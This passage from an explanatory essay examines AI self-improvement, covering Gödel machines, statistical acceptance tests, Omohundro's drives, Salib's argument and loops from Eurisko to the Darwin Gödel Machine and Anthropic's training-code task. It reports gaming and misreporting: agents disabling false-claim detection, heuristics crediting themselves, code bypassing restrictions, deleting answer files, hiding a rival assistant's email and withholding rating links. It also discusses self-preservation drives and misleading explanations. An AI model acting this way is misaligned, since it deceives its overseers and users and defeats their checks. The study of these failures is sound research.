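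Language models weakened the case that measuring self-improvement requires either a formal account of intelligence or a simulation of the world. Developers trained them mainly to predict text that people had already written, and the models became better at many tasks without either. The law professor Peter Salib pointed out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that the same was true of GPT-4 compared with GPT-3. If abilities usually rise together, a sample of tasks gives some evidence about the rest. Developers can then compare two general systems well enough to choose between them, using records of the world instead of a simulation.

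That evidence comes from models that people made larger and trained on more data. An improver that searches for whatever raises the score on the sample may find changes that help only with those tasks, so the correlation could fail once the improver relies on it. Karnofsky's doubt about knowing that a change helps in every domain therefore still stands, but the evidence weakens his inference that self-improvement cannot start without such knowledge.

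### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already worked out a version of the formal option in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and may be quite poor at it. The other searches through possible proofs, pairing each with a proposed rewrite. The machine's utility is the total reward it expects from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

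u(*s*, *Env*) = E[Σ r(τ) | *s*, *Env*], summed over all time steps τ from now to *T*.

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, and r(τ) is the reward it receives at step τ. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has a proof that

u(if it makes the rewrite now) > u(if it goes on searching).

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore worth more than waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. This guarantee depends on the utility function and on the axioms, the statements the machine assumes in its proofs.

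These axioms have to cover the environment as well as the hardware and the initial program. The reward is an input from outside, such as the penalty a robot receives when it bumps into an obstacle. A proof about future reward therefore needs premises about how the environment responds to the machine's outputs. These premises may be weak, perhaps stating only that some computable process produces the inputs. But without any premises about the environment, the machine could not prove that any change in its behaviour towards that environment was worthwhile.

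Some rewrites need very little of this. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. It may be easy to prove that the change is worth the negligible time it takes to install, whatever the machine's exact utility is. This fits the first row of the table, the same outputs with fewer resources.

Other rewrites would lead the machine to act extensively in the world. Schmidhuber supposes that a machine with a life of 100 years and a hard problem might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. The problem could be purely mathematical, as in another of his examples, where the machine earns more reward the sooner it settles Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Such a machine could justify the ten-year project only if its axioms describe more than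 its own memory and processor. Otherwise it cannot prove that collecting materials would help, and it has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove.

Schmidhuber also notes that in some environments the machine would gain the most utility by becoming less intelligent. If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher. The Gödel machine therefore measures utility rather than general competence, and becomes more competent only where that increases its utility. Karnofsky expected a formal account of intelligence to be necessary. Schmidhuber avoids the need for one, but requires a formal description of the environment instead.

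For the warehouse, that would require axioms about traffic, drivers and customers from which one could prove that a new forecasting model would increase parcel deliveries, and nobody has such axioms. Later systems that borrow the name usually replace the proof with a test. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) lists two of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates rewrites on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which versions to develop further based on how well their descendants do. A test needs no axioms about the environment, but its result depends partly on chance.

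### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose the improver produces 1,000 new versions of a system, none of them better than the current one. Every version has a true skill of 80, meaning it would score 80 out of 100 on an endless supply of tasks. The test is finite, so each measured score differs from 80 by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A test of 400 pass-or-fail tasks would have an error of this size, because √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two points in 100.

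About two-thirds of the versions will score between 78 and 82, but the improver keeps the version with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so that version's expected score is 80 + 3.24 × 2 ≈ 86.5.

| Versions tested | Expected score of the best | Its true skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80 |
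| 10 | 83.1 | 80 |
| 100 | 85.0 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 86.5 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 87.7 | 80 |

The apparent gain grows with the number of versions, and an engineer cannot tell it from a real gain using the 400 results alone. To check, the engineer can stop the search and test the winning version, unchanged, on 400 tasks that were not used to choose it. The chance error in its first score does not carry over to the new tasks, so its expected score is 80 again. The probability that it reaches 86.5 a second time is about 1 in 1,700.

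Noise also hides real progress. If one of the 1,000 versions has a true skill of 82, it will get the highest score only about one time in 60, because it has to beat the luckiest of the 999 others. The improver would do better to retest its leading candidates on new tasks than to install the top scorer at once.

The same effect can occur when people do the selecting. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. Some companies tested several private versions of a model there and published only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice and found that testing 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points.

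New tasks do not expose every false gain. If a version exploits a bug in the scoring program, it will score just as well on new tasks that the same program marks. Detecting that kind of false gain takes a different scorer, or a person who reads the answers.

### Deciding when to accept an update

An improver's test also becomes less reliable over many rounds, because each decision to keep or discard a version passes some information about the test tasks into the next round. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. When the agents accepted every update with a higher validation score, 45.59% of the accepted updates were inferior on average. The researchers attribute this to noise from small samples and the repeated use of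 the same validation tasks.

The proposed remedy, TRUST, requires stronger evidence before accepting an update. Each proposed update has an evidence value that starts at 1, rises after a task on which the new version clearly does better than the old one, and falls after a task on which it does worse. TRUST accepts the update only if the value passes a threshold, such as 20 when the permitted error level for that round is 0.05. The rule requires stronger evidence from tasks that earlier rounds may have used. With TRUST, the share of inferior updates fell to 2.78%, and the agents finished with higher scores than under other statistical acceptance rules. The mathematical guarantee depends on the designer's estimate of how much reusing tasks can bias the results.

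*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's rule with a statistical test. The system freezes a candidate, compares it with the current version on newly drawn tasks, and installs it only if it passes the test. The system also limits the total chance of error over the whole run. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of ever installing a version that is no better, the system might allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, about 0.83% in the second, about 0.42% in the third, and so on, keeping the total within 5%.

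They tested the idea on a program for numerical integration, where they could calculate the true effect of every change. In 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, one policy installed any change that looked better on a sample of eight tasks. At one of the two accuracy levels they studied, 76.5% of its runs included at least one installed change that brought no improvement.

Reliable evidence of a gain takes many paired comparisons. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number. For a gain of two points in 100, with a 5% chance of accepting a useless change and an 80% chance of accepting this one, it gives about 45,000 comparisons. For a gain of ten points, it gives about 1,800. Other tests may need fewer, but an improver that makes many small gains will still spend much of its effort confirming them.

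A system that passes all these tests has shown that it does better on one declared objective. Schmidhuber's proof would establish that the change is best for the machine's entire future, and Wu and colleagues state that their certificate does not. They also place the evaluator, the test data and the error budget in a protected layer that the candidates cannot rewrite. The guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's, but the improver needs no model of the world, only tasks that somebody has drawn from the world.

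### Why a goal-seeking agent might improve itself

So far the improver has raised a score because engineers assigned it one. A planner could also choose to improve itself without being given a score, if it predicts that an improved version would do more for its goal. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this argument at a conference in March 2008. His paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), describes several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Goal-seeking systems would tend to improve themselves, represent their goals clearly, protect those goals from change, protect themselves and acquire resources.

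Omohundro (2008) weighs the benefits of self-improvement against its drawbacks over time. He argues that some changes to a system's own software or physical structure would help it reach its goals over its entire future, so their benefits can be huge. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his presentation, he argued that blocking a system's access to its own code would not be enough to prevent self-improvement, because a sufficiently intelligent system would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. It might, for example, build another program to do what it is not allowed to do itself.

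For the warehouse agent, whether retraining the world model increases total deliveries depends on the time horizon. Suppose the agent's planner can divert computing power to retraining, which would mean five fewer deliveries today but two more each day from tomorrow.

- If the utility function counts only today's parcels, retraining is worth −5 and the planner rejects it.
- If the function counts the next 30 days, retraining is worth −5 + 29 × 2 = 53 and the planner chooses it.

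Nobody has told the second planner to improve anything, and it has no metric for intelligence. It needs only a prediction about parcels, so self-improvement is an instrumental goal that it can measure only through its model of the world.

Omohundro's main example was a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless designers built it very carefully, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources. The example does not show that narrow programs are dangerous in themselves, because he defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot that fits this definition can choose from far more than chess moves. An ordinary chess program does not fit it, because it searches only over chess moves, and no sequence of legal moves can unlock a door or copy a file.

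### Salib's argument that an AI might refuse

Salib accepts the usual argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would endanger people, and applies it to an AI deciding whether to build a better one. The successor might have different goals and would be more able to achieve them. An AI that understood this would have the same reason as people to avoid creating the successor. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

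Copying the goal into the successor may not help. If an AI receives credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule receives credit only for its own, so the two compete for the same metal. Salib argues that even a shared objective would not be enough, because AI systems often learn goals that differ from the objective used to train them. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which needed a key, in settings where keys were scarce. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An AI that had learned the goal of bending metal into paper clips might therefore train a successor whose goal is to cast them. That successor would be an improvement by the shared objective but a failure by the first AI's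 own goals.

He thinks AI systems will probably become able to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and then to give a successor the right goals, since each ability seems to require most of what the one before it requires. An AI at roughly human level would then see the danger before it could remove it, and would prefer to wait before improving itself. People might continue to improve AI in the meantime, so Salib's prediction of a plateau holds only if the AI systems' preference prevails.

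Omohundro foresaw part of this. He warned that a change which subtly altered a system's goals could be very bad by the standards of its current goals, and he expected the system to study itself carefully before making any change. He also expected it to write its goals down clearly and then protect them. Salib doubts that such self-study would succeed, arguing that current training methods spread a system's goals across billions of parameters that nobody, including the system itself, can interpret. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues on self-modification does not cover this case, because it applies only to an agent that knows what each change does.

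The strength of his argument depends on the kind of improvement. A rewrite that provably gives the same outputs more efficiently doesn't change the system's behaviour, so an AI has little reason to fear that its goals will change. Salib regards faster hardware as a limited and fairly low-risk form of self-improvement, though he thinks a large increase in speed might still produce new priorities. Retraining is riskier because it changes the parameters that contain the goals. If his argument is right, an AI would be most reluctant to pursue the improvements that are hardest to measure.

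### An improver with no goals to protect

Neither Omohundro's reason for starting self-improvement nor Salib's reason for stopping it applies to the warehouse improver. It tests changes because engineers programmed it to. It does not compare the future with and without a change, and its metric has no term for its own survival or for the goals of the agent it modifies. If its search space included its own code, and a version of the system without the improver scored higher on the held-out records, it would install that version.

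Salib says in a footnote that his argument does not cover narrow systems that people use to improve AI. He is answering the claim that an AI would improve itself as a rational means to its goals, and a system without even a basic model of its own goals cannot reason that way. He calls the possibility that people will use narrow systems like this a serious danger that deserves close scrutiny.

Tallinn had described how little such a system would need in his email of 15 May 2011. An oracle might work out how to improve itself but not do it, because it lacks the drive. But a master program in the user's place could repeatedly request better code from the oracle and install it. The improvements would continue until a person or a test in the loop stopped them, even if no part of the system had a reason to want them.

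## What automated improvement systems have done

Since the late 1970s, programmers have built loops like the one Tallinn described, in which a program (the proposer) suggests changes and a test (the evaluator) scores them on a metric to determine which to keep. The evaluator may measure something as narrow as running time even when the proposer is a language model with some knowledge of almost every subject. Success in such a loop does not show that improvement is possible without general intelligence, because the proposer may be supplying it. Success with a proposer limited to one domain can show this, but only for that domain.

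### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on Eurisko in 1976. The program looked for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could rewrite another. Each had a score between 0 and 1,000, called its Worth, which reflected how useful it had been.

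Eurisko's best-known result came from a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of ships. The rules filled more than 100 pages. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game and a conventional starting fleet. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules for later changes. It ran some 10,000 battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, and used 1,300 hours of computing time.

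The resulting fleet won the national tournament in 1981. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the features that the program had exploited, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different design.

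Many of Eurisko's advantages in the tournament were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so after the first hit they still had enough crew. This was a success for Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but a navy using the same simulation to plan real ships would have ended up with a useless design that scored well.

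One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced gamed the score more directly. Its Worth quickly reached 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. He found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rated heuristics by their record of discoveries, so any rule that could edit the record would do well, and this one did so without having a goal of gaining credit. The rules could also edit any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat moved a small part of the program's code to where they could not change it. In 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed a protected layer for the evaluator that serves the same purpose.

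Eurisko was much less successful at improving itself. Lenat let the program rewrite its own control code, but the rewrites always introduced bugs. It occasionally sped up other parts of its code by substituting a faster equality test for a slower one, though most such substitutions also caused errors. In 500 hours of work on mathematics it considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting, but it devised no powerful heuristics specific to the subject.

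Lenat's explanation was that large programs contain thousands of interdependent pieces, so most random changes break something. He got better results after splitting the heuristics into small labelled pieces, which cut the average piece from 60 lines of code to three. Changes to small pieces with a known purpose were more likely to produce rules that made sense.

Lenat supplied the general intelligence in this loop. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Eurisko therefore shows that a program without common sense can find designs that experts miss, but not that it could have done so without a person's judgement.

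### AlphaDev

DeepMind's AlphaDev, announced in 2023, searched for programs without anyone reviewing its candidates. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to write very short programs that sort a few numbers. Larger sorting programs call these routines repeatedly, so small savings add up.

AlphaDev treats programming as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. An evaluator runs the unfinished program on test inputs and rewards it for correct outputs and for either being short or running quickly. A neural network that starts with no knowledge of programming learns which moves lead to high rewards, and a search uses its estimates to choose the next move. AlphaDev is thus a planner, but its world consists only of a processor's memory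 and registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use, and it can only add instructions.

AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. It equalled the human record of 28 instructions for four numbers, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46. One saving came from a step that computed the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no greater than C, so the program only needed to compute the smaller of A and B.

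The results also differed depending on whether programs were judged by length or speed. AlphaDev's shortest program for lists of up to five numbers had 63 instructions, 45% fewer than the 115 in the human version. When the team trained AlphaDev on measured running time instead, its program was only about 6% faster than the human one. Programs with branches, which skip some instructions depending on the input, can be short without being fast. For the public software library, the team chose a program of 43 instructions over one of 42 because the longer one translated into faster code.

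The new routines in that library were up to 70% faster on sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% faster on sequences longer than 250,000. In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) also describe a 30% speed-up for part of a hashing function, which computers use to look up stored data. They acknowledge that the method has limitations as programs grow longer.

Sorting three numbers leaves little room for gaming the score because the test includes every possible order. The researchers also proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can do it, by checking about 10³² possibilities with shortcuts that ruled out many at once. Such a proof was infeasible for four or more numbers. Another task was decoding numbers in a compact file format. Its test used 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases, which gives weaker protection against gaming.

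AlphaDev is good evidence that an improver can make widely used software faster without general intelligence. Its learned search was not always necessary. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a method that makes random changes and usually keeps those that help. This method matched AlphaDev's program lengths for sorting three, four and five numbers when it started from a nearly optimal human program, but it did worse on the programs with branches.

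People chose AlphaDev's task, excluded illegal instructions and translated the results for the library. The evidence covers only short programs with a clear test. Finding a faster sorting routine did not make AlphaDev noticeably better at finding the next one.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models let researchers generate suggested changes to almost any program. In an early example, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied a code-improving program to its own code. The first version of this improver was a short program that sent a language model some code and a description of how the code would be scored. It prompted the model for better versions, tested them and returned the best.

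To improve the improver in the same way, STOP needs a score for improvers. Each task consists of a starting solution *s* and a utility function *u*. An improver *I* uses the language model *L* to produce a new solution, *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*). The meta-utility of *I* is the average score of its solutions over a set of tasks *D*:

û(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)), summed over all tasks (*u*, *s*) in *D*.

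Here |*D*| is the number of tasks. Suppose an improver works on three programs and the results score 50, 60 and 70, for a meta-utility of 60. If a revised improver would get 55, 70 and 70, its meta-utility is 65. The current improver therefore returns the revised one, which carries out the next round. The formula measures skill at improving programs for the listed tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver with more of this skill may still be worse at improving itself.

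The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label showing whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even, but a few labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the original improver produced programs with an average accuracy of about 61%, and one to three rounds of self-improvement raised that average. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, self-improvement lowered average accuracy, and only three of 25 runs gained three points or more. Accuracy also fell with Mixtral, another weaker model.

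An improver developed on this puzzle with GPT-4 then did better than the original on five other problems, without further changes.

| Problem | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
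| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The gains carried over because GPT-4 had proposed general methods of search. One keeps several good solutions and develops each further. Another sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. Programmers had known these methods for decades. GPT-4 had presumably learned them from text, and STOP provided a way to test them.

The loop also selected programs that scored well because of flaws in its tests. An early scoring function did not handle answers in an unexpected format, and it gave a program that returned them an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers did not enforce limits on the use of the language model, programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them. In a separate trial of 10,000 proposals per model, 0.42% of GPT-4's and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's contained code that bypassed a restriction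 on what the program could do. Adding a written warning did not reduce these rates.

STOP never changes the language model itself, so Zelikman and colleagues do not call it full recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system helps build a more capable one.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar loop to problems its users choose. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's two main components. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The search space is every program the language model can write from the user's starting code, and the metric is whatever the evaluator computes.

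*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve in scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training language models. Google DeepMind reported that one such improvement made a part of its training software 23% faster and cut the total training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models to propose changes, so it slightly sped up the training of models that its later versions could use.

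Other groups have reproduced much of the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open version that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine benchmarks, though the two systems may have used different amounts of compute. Researchers outside Google can evidently build a competitive improvement loop with a capable language model and a good evaluator.

Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months refining their goals. Before the system found valid solutions, they had to discover constraints they had not thought to state. If an engineer asks for a lighter bridge and forgets to require that it carry lorries, the best-scoring design may collapse under them. An improver can exploit such a gap without tampering with anything, because the evaluator measures exactly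 what the engineer wrote.

The general intelligence in this loop comes from the language model that proposes programs and the people who decide what counts as a good one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Like STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve usually works on other programs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and test software. The system picks an agent from its archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new agent on programming tasks. Instead of keeping one version, as STOP does, it keeps many agents that work, even if they are not the best so far, because a mediocre version may lead to a much better one later.

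An agent's score is the share of benchmark tasks it solves. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Some of such a gain can be luck, but luck added only about five points in the earlier example of 100 equally good versions, so it is unlikely to explain a 30-point rise.

In one experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got full marks by disabling the detection of these false claims, so its score did not show whether the claims had stopped.

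The changes included better tools for editing files and better ways to compare attempted solutions. The language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to modify stayed the same, and the agents could not edit that procedure. The ability to read a program and guess what might improve it came from the language model, which people had trained.

Later systems have changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a version partly by its descendants' scores. Suppose version A scores 45 and its descendants average 42, while version B scores 40 and its descendants average 50. A search based only on each version's own score would continue from A, but one based on descendants' scores would continue from B. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

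Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure that modifies the agents editable too, which was one of the parts fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this approach led to improvements across several domains. The change brings the self-improvement loop closer to Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, but these systems still depend on a language model for their ideas.

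### Anthropic's training-code task

The AI company Anthropic has used the same improvement task to compare successive versions of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), each model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. The model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The metric is running time, and the edited code must pass a fixed set of correctness checks.

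Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training would not speed up by the same factor. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same while the proposer became more capable, so the newer model accounts for most or all of the difference.

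Anthropic also tried a less familiar research problem, in which a weak AI model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the score overstated the practical value of their work.

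People still had an advantage in choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

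### Where the general competence lies

| System | Metric | Search space | Result | Source of general competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko (1976–1982) | Worth of heuristics; wins in simulated battles | Concepts, heuristics and fleet designs | Won two national tournaments | Lenat, who reviewed its work |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Correct output, with short length or low running time | Sequences of processor instructions | Sorted five numbers with 42 instructions instead of 46 | None in the search itself |
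| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | Average score on a set of tasks | The improver's own code | Improved with GPT-4 but got worse with GPT-3.5 | Language model |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Chosen by the user | Versions of the user's program | Cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Language model and the users |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Share of programming tasks solved | The agent's own code | Rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Language model |
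| Anthropic's task (2025–2026) | Running time of code that passes fixed checks | Changes to training code | Speed-up rose from about 3 to 52 times | Language model |

The metrics in this table are all fairly narrow, and only AlphaDev succeeded without a broadly competent model or person guiding the search. AlphaDev shows that a system without general intelligence can improve programs when they are short and a computer can test them quickly. To extend that conclusion to designing better AI, we would need an example of a similarly narrow system that had done so.

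The experiments with language models suggest instead that breadth may be necessary. STOP used the same loop with three models and improved reliably only with the strongest. Results on Anthropic's task improved greatly as its models advanced. Neither result proves that breadth was necessary, since the better models were also better programmers. A language model trained only on code and technical manuals might have done as well. A fair test would compare such a model with a general model of equal programming skill in the same loop.

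These results bear on Karnofsky's doubt in 2011 that a program less intelligent than a person could improve itself alone. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine both ran for many steps without a person choosing the changes, and both became better at their tasks. However, they improved only the code around a language model. They relied on the model's existing general competence and did not increase it.

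### From faster code to faster research

A company may be able to improve its AI without a fully automatic loop if the models make its researchers much more productive. Anthropic says that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code is not necessarily more useful work. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the real figure was somewhat lower.

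In September 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with a 52-fold speed-up on one task. If improving the speed of code takes up a tenth of research time, and that part becomes 52 times as fast while nothing else changes, research as a whole becomes 1/(0.9 + 0.1/52) ≈ 1.11 times as fast. Even if the sped-up work took up half of research time, research as a whole would become only 1.96 times as fast, just short of a doubling.

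Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. At Anthropic, for example, models now write code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. Similarly, AlphaEvolve improved one part of Gemini's training software by 23%, but this reduced training time by only 1%.

A modest gain could still build on itself if each better AI system helped to produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs become inputs to its later development, as when AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of Gemini. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep increasing the rate of progress without growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. The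 paper derives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in several models of AI progress.

In such a loop, better AI speeds up research, but further improvements may become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. Each doubling will then take 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 times as long as the one before, so progress will slow unless the company adds people or computers. If each doubling instead made research three times as fast, the next would take two-thirds as long, and progress would accelerate with the same staff and equipment.

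Progress could slow even with AI systems doing all the research, if each discovery was much harder than the last. It could also accelerate while people still chose the research questions, provided that the AI systems' contribution grew faster than the difficulty of the work.

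## Tracing how a narrow objective could affect the world

A metric describes what a part searches for, but the part runs on a physical computer and its results usually go somewhere. The warehouse improver, for example, changed the vans' route while searching only for accuracy on old records. An engineer who wants to know whether a narrow part could do harm can take one part at a time and trace four routes from it to the outside world:

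- the actions the part may take
- the outputs that people or other programs carry out
- the computing power, energy and money that its calculations use
- the features of hardware or software that its search happens to exploit

### Actions in use and under test

In June 2011 Karnofsky wrote that nearly all software works like Google Maps, making predictions and suggestions for people to consider. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research group that Karnofsky later criticised, disagreed in a 2012 reply. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software waits for approval because they mostly notice the software that communicates with them.

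Such programs act constantly, but their search spaces restrict what they can do directly. A fuel controller can only choose a ratio of fuel to air, so it could damage the engine but couldn't send an email. Actions within the search space can still do serious harm. For example, a program that only places orders can lose a great deal of money.

An engineer also has to consider what candidates can do during testing, because an improver that searches over programs has to run them to score them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects accounts from researchers who use evolutionary search, which copies the better-scoring candidates with random changes. In one experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output came to target answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared, although the programs were clearly broken. One candidate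 had deleted the target files. The scoring program gave full marks when the files were missing, so other candidates got full marks too.

The metric in that experiment concerned only the text of an answer, but the search could affect the file system because the candidates ran with permission to delete files.

### Outputs that somebody carries out

A part that only returns answers can still affect the world if someone acts on them, even when it has few answers to choose from. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests language models that mark each of a user's emails READ or IGNORE. In one version, a colleague's email recommends a better email assistant. In the control version, it recommends a better assistant for the chat program Slack. A model that marks the first email IGNORE more often than the second makes the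 user less likely to hear about a replacement for the model. In another test, a customer service model is told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It can raise its average rating by withholding the link from angry customers.

The researchers used eight such settings, and every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of them. They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful step-by-step reasoning. In each pair, the later model gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. These are general models with broad knowledge of people and software. A simple mail filter has no concept of a rival assistant, so it would single out such an email only if its training had happened to reward that.

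In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky thought the last line of Karnofsky's program, which reports the winning plan to the user, would be much harder than it looked. A chess program can justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an adviser recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check the claim. A useful adviser therefore has to choose what to explain and how.

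He described how a program might make that choice formally. It models both the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and gives the explanation with the best match. Such a program is already a planner whose actions are messages and whose utility function scores the state of a person's mind.

Yudkowsky adapted an example of the danger from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would end the disease at no cost and make the forecast come true. A program that instead scored only the final outcome might give a false explanation if that led people to carry out its preferred plan, and one that scored the user's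 happiness might persuade the user to take drugs.

The warehouse agent could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a manager has to approve the bridge plan, which delivers 97 parcels a day on average. If the manager rejects it, the vans take the slow road and deliver 95. The agent can choose between two true explanations. The full one mentions that about three days in 100 will have no deliveries, and the manager approves the plan 60% of the time after reading it. The short one gives only the average, and the approval rate is 90%.

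| What the program scores | Full explanation | Short explanation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected parcels after the manager decides | 0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 95 = 96.2 | 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 95 = 96.8 | Short |
| Share of the plan's known risks that the text mentions | 100% | 0% | Full |

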